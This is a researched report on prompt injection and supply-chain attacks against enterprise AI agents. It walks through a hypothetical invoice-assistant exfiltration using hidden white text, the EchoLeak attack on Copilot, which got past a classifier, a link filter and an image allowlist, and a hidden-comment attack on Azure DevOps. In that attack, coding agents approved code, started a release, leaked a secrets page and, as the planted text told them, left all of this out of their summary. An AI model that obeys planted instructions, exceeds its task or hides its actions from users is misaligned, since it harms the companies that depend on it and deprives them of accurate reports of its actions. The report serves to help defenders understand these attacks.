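# Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks on enterprise AI systems

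## The parts of an enterprise AI system and who is trusted

Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks are the two main ways outsiders turn a company's own AI systems against it. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or shared document that the system reads, and the language model acts on them against the wishes of the people it works for. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a part of the system that the company obtained from someone else, such as a model file, software package, plugin or online service. How far the attacker gets after that depends largely on settings the company chose, such as which accounts the system can use, how long its keys stay valid and which outside addresses it may contact.

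Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks both target AI workloads. A workload is a model in use and the software, data, credentials and services around it. Many workloads are now agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often over many steps. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that every component of an agent, such as a tool, data source or memory, gives attackers another way in.

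### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's accounts department uses an invoice assistant, an agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up purchase records, drafts replies and can schedule payments. A clerk asks it to check the newest invoice from a packaging supplier and, if the invoice is correct, schedule payment for the due date.

The system prompt is in place before the clerk types anything. It contains standing instructions from the company's IT staff that describe the assistant's job and limits, and changing it requires an administrator account. The clerk's request, called the user message, comes next. Because the clerk has logged in, the software can identify them and look up what they are allowed to do.

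The assistant now needs the invoice. The host, an ordinary program around the model, opens the accounts mailbox and fetches the supplier's email with its attachment. A host may fetch documents before it calls the model or wait for the model to request them. The supplier, or someone writing in the supplier's name, wrote the content, but the host used the company's credential to open the mailbox.

The host joins the system prompt, the clerk's message, the email and descriptions of the available tools into one long text. This is the context window: all the text a model reads before it produces its next output, whatever its source. The host sends it to the model under the company's account with the model provider. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the step that follows as

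$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the language model and $a_t$ is the action it produces at step $t$. The model samples that action from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt $p$, the record $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ of all earlier actions and their results, and the memory $M_t$, which includes the system prompt. Once the host has fetched the supplier's email, the email is part of $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$.

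The expression has no term for who wrote each part of the input, which fairly reflects how the models work. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) concede that current architectures do not rigorously separate user and operator instructions from untrusted material in the same prompt. They advise developers to mark each part clearly, which helps, but the model processes the markers as more input. Siu and colleagues supply the missing source information from outside the model. They classify sources as authenticated, such as a logged-in user, or unauthenticated, such as a web page, and then ask which input led to a given action. They treat a perfect answer to that question as a theoretical ideal.

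The model's output is also text. To take an action, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that the host software executes. In the clerk's case, the call might name the payment tool, a supplier number, an amount and a date. The model cannot pay anyone itself. The host runs the call with a credential that administrators gave the assistant in advance, so the finance system receives a valid request from a known account. The resulting confirmation or error message goes into the context window, and the model produces its next output. This repeats until the model writes an answer for the clerk.

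*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on who authorises what in such a loop. It places the security decision between the tool call and its execution, treating the call as only a proposal until other software decides whether the clerk, the task and the company's rules permit it. The review found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

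### The parts that come from elsewhere

The manufacturer wrote the system prompt and some connecting code. Other people made nearly everything else.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A company can rent a model over the internet, in which case the weights stay with the provider, or download the weights as a file and run the model itself. Running it requires model-serving software, a program that loads the file and answers requests over the network. Every prompt and answer passes through this software. The serving software and the host both depend on packages, which are ready-made libraries that programmers install from public registries. A package normally runs with all the rights of the program that loads it, so a small library for parsing dates can usually read whatever the host can read.

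Companies that use several models often put an AI gateway in front of them. The gateway routes requests to the different providers and usually holds the access keys for all of them. This makes administration easier, but an attacker who compromised the gateway could steal all the keys stored there.

Tool servers and skills are newer, and unlike most packages they supply text for the model as well as code. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It comes with a written description of each tool, which the host copies into the context window so that the model can choose among them. A skill is an installable bundle of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. Whoever writes a tool description or a skill can therefore give the model instructions directly. Researchers call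 attacks that abuse tool descriptions tool poisoning. The company also connects the agent to online services such as mail, file storage, chat and finance software, which hold the data and act on requests from the agent's accounts.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks the parties to an agent by how much its design should trust them. Developers come first, then the operator (here, the manufacturer) and its users. The environment, which includes web pages, emails and tool results, ranks lowest, and the people behind outside components get no trust at all. But Chu observes that, in practice, most agents treat material from the environment as highly trustworthy and assume that installed tools, packages and models are harmless.

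### Trust boundaries, tokens and least privilege

Security engineers describe this kind of mismatch in terms of a trust boundary. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes is trustworthy on the other. Validation code lets data cross the line. A program violates the boundary when it mixes the two kinds of data in one data structure or message. By that definition, a context window that contains an outside email looks like a violation by design. Validation, the usual fix, is poorly suited to this case because code can check that an invoice number has eight digits but has no comparable check for whether a paragraph of English contains something a model might act on.

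Some violations are plainer, and a developer can fix them. GCVE's *Trust Boundary Violation*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists an April 2026 advisory about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Other programs could wake the agent by sending it a message, and OpenClaw put the contents of that message into the trusted system channel of the prompt instead of treating them as an untrusted event. The sender had to authenticate first, but knowing who sent a message does not establish that its contents should be trusted as much as the owner's instructions.

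Online services identify an agent by its access tokens, which are strings that let whoever holds them use an account or service without a password. According to Surapani and colleagues, API keys, the long-lived secrets that many services issue to programs, also work for anyone who has them, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats the theft of such credentials as a separate threat, where an attacker copies one from an agent or a tool and uses it elsewhere. Many tokens carry scopes, which are short labels for what the holder may do, but these are coarse. For example, a scope that permits sending email doesn't limit the recipients, the subject or the task the email is for.

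The principle of least privilege is to give each component only the permissions its task needs, which limits what a stolen token or a misled program can do. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, and it is widely accepted. It is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs. A payroll program does the same few things every month, so an administrator can list its permissions once. An agent chooses its tools as it works, and administrators who cannot foresee the task are tempted to grant every permission it might need. Díaz and colleagues want permissions to follow the user's current request, so that an agent helping with creative writing cannot delete files during that task. This is sensible, but some component must first work out correctly what the request is, and that can also require a judgement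 about language.

### The confused deputy

Even a program with modest permissions can use them for the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. Hardy's colleagues gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics there. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

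Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission attached to it, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. A program like this is called a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them.

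Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the billing file, and an ordinary user would not have had one.

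*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the pattern where one agent passes a request to another is not specific to AI. It rates agents built on language models as especially prone to it because developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt. Tymshare's compiler received the harmful file name through one known input, which a programmer could have tried to guard, but an agent can receive a harmful request from any sentence in its context window.

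### What the invoice assistant reads, holds and depends on

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out giving an agent a payment tool. Software firms have nonetheless brought agents into accounts departments. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for supplier invoices in PDF form. Administrators assign the permission sets that define what the agent can read and change. Companies can choose whether suppliers write to that mailbox directly. Microsoft notes that if suppliers do not, employees review the invoices first and can spot fraud.

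Suppliers email the manufacturer's assistant directly, so anyone who has the address can send text to the model. Its other inputs are the system prompt, the clerks' messages, purchase records, tool descriptions, one skill and the results of its own tool calls.

Its permissions are broader than the job description suggests. It can read the whole accounts mailbox and save draft replies there. Clerks send the replies themselves, but the assistant's mail token also allows it to send mail. It can read every purchase record, including those of suppliers unrelated to the invoice it is handling. It can schedule a payment, which goes out with the next weekly run unless someone cancels it. All the clerks share one assistant with one service account, so the finance system records the assistant's name and not the name of the clerk who made the request.

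| Outside component | In the invoice assistant | What it holds or can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | A commercial model on a provider's machines | Every context window the host sends |
| Downloaded weights and serving software | A small model on the company's own server that turns scanned invoices into text | Suppliers' attachments |
| Packages | An open-source agent framework and the libraries it installs | Whatever the host can read, tokens included |
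| AI gateway | Open-source software that the company runs itself | Access keys for two model providers |
| Tool servers | One for mail and one for finance, from different makers | The mail token; the finance token |
| Skill | Invoice-matching instructions from a public collection | The context window |
| Online services | Hosted mail and finance software | The data itself and the power to pay |

### Where an attacker can stand

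Chu sorts attackers into outsiders who can only place content where an agent will find it, people with legitimate but limited access, and people who compromise components upstream. It makes sense for a company planning its defences to widen the second group to include everyone already inside the network, since a disloyal employee and an attacker who has stolen that employee's password can reach the same machines.

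Someone who can only send text has no account and cannot run code. For the invoice assistant, that is anyone who knows or guesses the mailbox address. They may never see the system prompt or even a reply, and an attack's success depends entirely on what the model does with the text and which tools it has at that moment. This is a weak position, but attacking from it requires almost no resources and is possible from anywhere in the world.

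The person who controls a component may be the maker of a tool server, the volunteer who maintains a package, or an attacker who has taken over either one's account. Malicious code in a component can do harm without misleading the model, because it runs with the permissions of the surrounding program. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example similar to the invoice assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they record every action under the trusted agent's identity.

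The defences differ accordingly. Chu offers a proof that a control which reads only one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack that lies wholly in another. The proof is short because it assumes that no part of the attack reaches the control, but its practical consequence is easy to overlook. Even a good filter on incoming email gives the manufacturer no information about the software package that opens the attachments.

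An attacker already inside the network has a working login or access to one machine. They can send requests to the gateway, the serving software and the tool servers, even if the company never exposed these to the internet, and can search configuration files for tokens. Companies have dealt with such intruders for decades, but AI workloads give intruders more to find. An attacker who starts with only an email address can also become an insider in effect, because anyone who obtains a valid token can use the account it belongs to.

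## What prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an untrusted source makes a model act against the wishes of those it works for. The attacker's text is called the planted instruction. Prompt injection is the obvious attack for someone who knows only the invoice assistant's email address. They might send an invoice with a line at the bottom telling the model to forward last month's correspondence to an outside address.

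The manufacturer trusts its suppliers for some decisions and not others, so whether a source is "untrusted" depends on the decision. A supplier can state what it delivered and what it charges, but it cannot decide who receives the manufacturer's email. *Beyond Instruction Override*, an Amazon study by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), therefore defines an injection as planted content that attempts to influence a decision its source is not authorised to determine. By this definition, an injection need not contain a command, and a document full of commands may be harmless.

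### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore its directions and print a taunt, and it did, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison argued that this was a security exploit and proposed calling it prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) explained that developers were building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed, which let any user override the developer's instructions. That same week, Twitter users did this to a recruitment company's bot that answered posts about remote work, getting it to reveal its instructions and, in one case, to threaten the president.

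In those attacks the attacker was the user, and security researchers now call this direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives in content that the system retrieves, such as a web page or an email. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Instructions on that page affected the model even when they were invisible to the user. The indirect form is the greater worry for most companies because the attacker needs no account and the user is honest.

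Greshake and colleagues also describe a case that doesn't fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection. A website adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies, and the visitor pastes it all into a chatbot. The injection is direct in that the user enters the instruction, but the user is also the victim.

### How it differs from jailbreaking, poisoning and misinformation

In jailbreaking, the user tries to get around the model maker's rules, for instance by inventing a scenario where the model has no restrictions. The attack doesn't require a third party, and the user gets what they asked for. Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the user's text impersonates something with more authority, such as the system prompt.

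Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection. The attacker tampers with training data, and the resulting change to the model's weights lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. Prompt injection does not change the weights and works only while the planted text is in the context window. Greshake and colleagues point out that it also takes less technical skill than planting a backdoor and requires almost no control over the model.

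Misinformation is the hardest of the three to separate from injection. Zhang and colleagues use the term only for false claims about a subject that the source is authorised to determine. Suppose a user asks an agent why a buyer wants a refund, and the buyer lies about damage. The agent is right to report what the buyer said, because the user asked for the buyer's own account. Detecting the lie would usually require independent evidence.

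### One stream of tokens

A language model reads its context window as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers process. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, stress that standard models use the same embedding for a token wherever it appears. The word "pay" therefore starts out as the same numbers in the manufacturer's system prompt and in a stranger's email.

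The host labels the parts of the input with role markers, special tokens that show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's result begins. Model makers train their models to give some roles priority over others. This training makes models tend to follow that priority, but no separate mechanism inside the model stops text labelled as a tool result from acting as a command. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

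Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify role markers from a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then labelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. Across four models, the probes still gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and "tool" never more than 20. Stating in plain text that a passage came from the user also pushed the model's internal representation towards "user". Planted commands succeeded more often when the probe classed them more strongly as user text.

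So the models seem to infer who is speaking largely from style and content, both of which an attacker controls. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may represent roles differently.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username. If the visitor types punctuation that ends the username early, followed by a command of their own, the database runs that command too. The standard fix is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so the database never interprets it as part of the command.

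Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with both inputs, but attacks through the data input still worked. Four days after coining the term, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he considered the two-input solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time.

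In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C argues that the analogy is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. A database engine is designed to treat commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction built in. Filters, labels and special training are attempts to add one.

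David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy that its owners could fix by changing how it received its authority, but David C thinks the risk in a language model will remain and that developers must limit the damage. He says only that there is "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

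Another difference is that a username is useful in a database even though it can never alter the command around it, whereas an invoice is only useful to an assistant if its contents affect what the assistant does.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the invoice assistant receives an email saying that the packaging supplier has a new bank account. The email gives a false account number but contains no command. If the manufacturer's rule is to pay the account in its own supplier records, the email is an injection, because its sender has no authority over which account is paid. If the rule is to pay whatever account the supplier names, a false number from a dishonest supplier is misinformation. An email from someone impersonating the supplier is an injection under either rule, because the impostor has no authority, even if the text is identical to that of a genuine email. A bare account number isn't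 strictly an instruction, but this report uses the term "planted instruction" for all such text.

An honest invoice may also contain instructions, such as a request to quote a reference number with the payment, and following them is part of the assistant's job. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an emailed travel claim stating that the department head has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, and a defence that blocked all influence from outside text would also block genuine approvals.

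Text hidden in an image is ordinary indirect injection, because the attacker's words still reach the model. Greshake and colleagues built an example for models that accept pictures, and the manufacturer's scanning model would likewise turn words in a scanned invoice into text. Concealment helps the attacker get past human readers, but the definition does not require it.

A prompt injection can affect an agent with long-term memory well after the agent reads it. Chu describes a document that an agent finds during a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, possibly with no detectable anomaly at either point. The effect persists, as in data poisoning, but the attacker's text is in a stored note and the model's weights are unchanged, so deleting the note removes it. The danger is that the agent may later read the note as its own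 record, with no sign that someone else wrote it.

### Attacks that alter the task without replacing it

Most tests of indirect injection use planted commands that divert the agent to a new task. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for what they call task tampering, in which the agent carries on with its assigned task but gets a detail wrong, such as an amount, a recipient or the wording of a message. The benchmark's 90 cases are set in three simulated workplaces: a company's internal assistant, a bot that helps maintain an open-source project, and a service that settles disputes between buyers and sellers. The attacker is a legitimate participant who can write only where someone in their role normally writes, and who does not know the user's exact request.

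Each request states how to settle the decision that the attack targets, so the agent has a right answer available. Even so, two annotators who checked 111 draft cases disagreed in about 15 per cent of them on whether the case met the authority condition. The researchers then revised or discarded the cases that failed.

In one case, a buyer wants a refund for a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises $899.99, and the buyer submits evidence meant to raise this to $1,074.99. The researchers wrote six versions of the evidence with the same goal, each targeting a different belief that the agent might act on. They did the same for the other cases where possible, which produced 1,343 attacks, plus 90 that combined several approaches. They tested the attacks on five models, with no defence and with seven defences. The table gives average success rates without a defence and with DRIFT's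 isolator, which uses a language model to find and remove suspicious text.

| Belief under attack | What the buyer's evidence does | No defence | Suspicious text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Tells the agent to issue the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Cites a false policy of adding repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | Warns that a smaller refund will lead to a payment reversal | 13.7% | 2.7% |
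| The available actions | Claims the system cannot process a smaller sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure | Claims the displayed sum leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | States the larger sum as the authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Earlier benchmarks mostly test attacks like the one in the first row. The isolator removed most of their effect, but it did far less against false statements about the facts or about what a figure means, which read like ordinary business content. Progent, a defence that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what values, barely reduced the average attack success rate, from 17.0 per cent with no defence to 15.4 per cent. The altered refund used the same refund tool as the legitimate task. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, cut the attack success rate to 1.3 per cent, but with no attack present,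 agents using it completed only 13.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 95.3 per cent without it.

The five models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, are well behind the strongest available in late 2026, so the absolute rates will soon be out of date. The benchmark is also probably easier than office work, because real requests rarely specify which record settles a question. The difference between the rows is more informative, because the attacker's goal was the same in each. That difference remained when the attacks were rewritten to be harder to detect.

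### Can anyone remove it completely?

The argument that current models will always be open to prompt injection has three premises: a useful agent must follow instructions in natural language, it must read text from people it has no reason to trust, and nothing in that text reliably marks how much authority it carries. The conclusion is that the agent will sometimes obey instructions an attacker has planted in the text.

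A model with a narrow job may not need to follow instructions. For example, a developer could train a model only to copy the date and amount from an invoice. An attacker might still get a false amount through, but could not make the model forward email. This approach suits much routine automation, but it works less well for agents, which companies buy to handle requests that nobody specified in advance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that agents take legitimate instructions from skills, stored memory and outside parties as part of their normal work.

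A company can keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions by separating planning from reading. But if an agent pays invoices, the amount on the invoice still has to reach the payment tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that false data can corrupt a tool call's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Separation can therefore stop text in an invoice from affecting which tool the agent calls, but a false amount can still change the payment.

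The premise about authority has received the most technical work, because engineers can try to give instructions a separate channel. StruQ, for example, puts instructions in their own part of the input and trains the model to follow instructions only from that part. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that this requires retraining the model and changing its interface, which may be difficult for a company that rents a closed model.

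*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed 90 degrees, so "pay" in an email has different numbers from "pay" in an instruction. In the model examined most closely, a simple classifier could then distinguish instructions from data perfectly from the first layer. Attacks succeeded less often on most tests, without any training against attacks. When the researchers gave planted text the instruction embedding instead, the model carried it out almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement. But many attacks still worked, and the model sometimes executed data even though the role of each token was fully readable inside it. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern after giving system, user and model text separate parallel streams. Both papers tested attacks on small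 models, so larger ones trained this way from the start might do better.

Pant and colleagues offer a proof that standard architectures cannot guarantee protection. One step concerns the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when guessing from a model's internal representation whether text is trusted, if both kinds are equally common:

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\right)$$

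The total variation distance (TV) is 1 when the two sets of representations never overlap and 0 when their distributions are identical. Any overlap makes some error unavoidable. Single embeddings overlap because instructions and emails share words. The proof assumes that representations also overlap in the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, but the resulting error could be tiny. Another step in the proof is that finite training cannot certify a model's behaviour over every possible way of encoding a message. This rules out a guarantee, but a model could still resist nearly all attacks. The theorem does not apply to designs that enforce separation, including those where an outside program authorises tool calls.

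Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument is harder to escape because it does not depend on how the model works. An agent may see exactly the same evidence when the department head really approved the travel claim as when an attacker invented the approval. It must then pay with the same probability $q$ in both cases, so it wrongly refuses the honest claim with probability $1-q$ and wrongly pays the attacker with probability $q$. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. To reduce both, the agent needs more evidence, which it could get by asking the user or checking a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable cases will always exist in a given system, but they expect these cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

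The same reasoning applies to a clerk who cannot check an approval, and companies employ clerks knowing that a good forgery will occasionally fool one. This seems to be the best reply to anyone who treats the conclusion as a reason to abandon agents. The argument proves only that some planted text will work.

The comparison with clerks is imperfect because an attacker can often test a thousand drafts privately on the same commercial model that the company uses, but could not try them on a clerk without arousing suspicion. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that emails refined against one model often worked unchanged on others, so one successful text may work against many companies. David C advises estimating the risk that remains after all precautions and, if a system's security cannot tolerate it, considering that the job may not suit a language model.

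## How a planted instruction becomes a breach

If some planted text will always work, a company's risk depends on what can happen after the model follows it. When GPT-3 followed Riley Goodside's planted sentence in 2022, it printed a taunt but did no harm, because the software around it only displayed text. An agent that follows a planted instruction produces a tool call instead, which takes effect only if the host runs it and the agent's credential permits it. To steal data, the attacker must also get it sent somewhere they can read it.

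### What theft needs, and what other harm needs

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can access private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. Access to private data is often the reason for having the agent.

Of these conditions, administrators are most likely to overlook a way for data to leave the system. An email tool is an obvious route, but Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request will also work, even one that only loads an image or shows the user a link. A web address can contain arbitrary text, so if the model puts a stolen password into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the request for that image sends the attacker the password.

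The three conditions can come from different products. MCP encourages users to combine tool servers from different makers, and a maker who supplies only mailbox access cannot know that the same agent also browses the web. A single tool server can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official server could read private code and public bug reports, which an attacker can file, and it could publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

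Willison's conditions concern data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to pay, delete or approve something needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has the authority to act, and no data has to come back to the attacker. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which text in a calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate smart-home devices. A company that checked its agents only against Willison's list could therefore approve one that reads strangers' email and can cancel orders, on the grounds that it has no access to confidential data.

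### An attack on the invoice assistant

Suppose a stranger wants the manufacturer's correspondence with its suppliers, perhaps to forge more convincing invoices. They know the address of the accounts mailbox and the name of the packaging supplier.

**The email arrives.** An attacker writes to the company under a supplier's name and attaches a plausible invoice. Below the signature, white text on a white background tells the company's AI assistant to collect last month's correspondence and send it to an outside address. The mail server accepts the email, which has done no harm yet and may sit in the mailbox for days.

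**The host retrieves it.** A clerk asks the assistant to check the newest invoice from the packaging supplier. The host searches the mailbox by supplier name, finds the forged email and copies its text, including the white type, into the context window. The attack depends on some luck, because the search would have returned a real invoice if the supplier had sent one after the forged email.

**The text redirects the task.** The context window now contains a request from the clerk and another from the stranger. The model may well ignore the stranger's request. If it doesn't, it next outputs a search of the mailbox for last month's messages instead of a lookup of the purchase record.

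**The host runs the tool calls.** The mailbox search looks normal because the assistant searches the mailbox all day. The messages it finds go into the context window, and the model writes a second call to send them. Sending mail is not part of the assistant's job, but if the mail tool server came with a sending tool that nobody removed, and the assistant's token allows it to send mail, the host runs the second call too.

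**The data leaves.** The manufacturer has a breach only when the mail service delivers the message. The model then checks the invoice and gives the clerk an ordinary answer, and the mail log contains one more message from a known account.

It is harder for a stranger to steal money through this assistant, because the finance system pays only the bank account in the manufacturer's own records. But a dishonest supplier could profit by putting text in its invoice that leads the assistant to schedule too large a payment or pay for the same delivery twice. This takes a single tool call, and the supplier doesn't need to see any of the manufacturer's data. The manufacturer has until the next weekly payment run to notice.

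### Removing one condition at a time

The manufacturer could let the assistant open only the email in question and the matching purchase record for each request. The assistant could then no longer open last month's correspondence. But a stranger posing as the supplier could still obtain the purchase record, which shows the agreed prices, and a dishonest supplier could still get an inflated payment.

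Removing the untrusted content is more difficult. Employees could review every invoice first, as Microsoft's payables agent allows. They would catch crude forgeries, but not instructions hidden in white text on a white background. Suppliers' text can also reach the assistant indirectly, such as through a delivery note that someone pasted into a purchase record months ago. Keeping out all text written by outsiders would end indirect injection by them, but it would also leave the assistant with no invoices to read.

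The manufacturer can easily delete the sending tool, but data could still leave through the draft replies the assistant saves. A planted instruction could make the assistant put stolen text at the bottom of a long draft, which a clerk might send without scrolling down. If the clerk's chat window displays images, the clerk's browser could also send the data out in an image address. Limits on outside addresses, known as egress control, help prevent this, but the list of permitted addresses needs upkeep. Brodt and colleagues cite ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which the permitted list still included an expired domain that an attacker could buy for $5.

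None of these measures affects the inflated payment. To stop the assistant from making that payment, the manufacturer would have to take away its payment tool and limit it to recommending payments. Planted text could then only make the assistant report that a false invoice is correct. The payment may still go through if the clerk has stopped checking the assistant's recommendations.

Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which he has seen this kind of data theft since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. That makes commercial sense, because the product needs private data and outside text to be useful. But the model is still just as likely to follow planted instructions, so the next researcher only has to find another route.

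### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security published an attack of this type on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) presents the account of the firm's research team, Aim Labs. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University, describes how the attack bypassed Microsoft's defences one after another.

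The attacker first emailed an employee. Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injection in incoming content, but the researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, and the classifier let them through. The employee did not have to open the email. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which its host searches the user's mail and documents for passages related to a question and copies them into the context window. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the host fetched the attacker's email along with internal files.

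The planted text then directed the model to copy sensitive material from the context window into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers made the link an image, which the employee's browser loaded automatically. The browser's security policy allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved address, which belonged to Microsoft Teams, could forward requests to other servers, so the data still reached the attacker.

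Ravia calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", in which an outsider's text makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see. Copilot was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, who reported it to Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates their report to January 2025 and the finished patch to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, according to Information Security Buzz, so customers had nothing to install. The vulnerability is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *EchoLeak* describes Microsoft's patches as emergency ones, although the fix took about four months.

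*EchoLeak* also describes the attack as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system. That claim is hard to accept, because Willison calls the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products, and Brodt and colleagues list a similar one against Bing Chat from June 2023. The attack was new in that the victim did not have to click anything. The term "zero-click" can mislead, though, because an employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. This requirement offers little protection to a company whose staff use Copilot every day.

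### Hidden text in Azure DevOps

EchoLeak sent data outside the company, but an attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, needed no outside address. Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published the attack on 21 July 2026. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article by Secure.com, which sells a competing kind of monitoring, describes the steps.

Microsoft supplies a tool server that lets coding agents work in Azure DevOps. The agent uses the credentials of whoever runs it. Rosales wrote a pull request with a harmless-looking code change and put instructions in a hidden comment in its description. The pull request's web page does not show such comments, but the tool server passes them to the agent verbatim.

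A developer then asked a coding agent to review the pull request. The planted text told the agent to approve the change, start a production release in another project called Payments, open an internal wiki page that held secrets, and post the page's contents as a comment on the pull request. It also told the agent to leave all of this out of its summary for the developer. The agent did all of it, and Manifold got the same result with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

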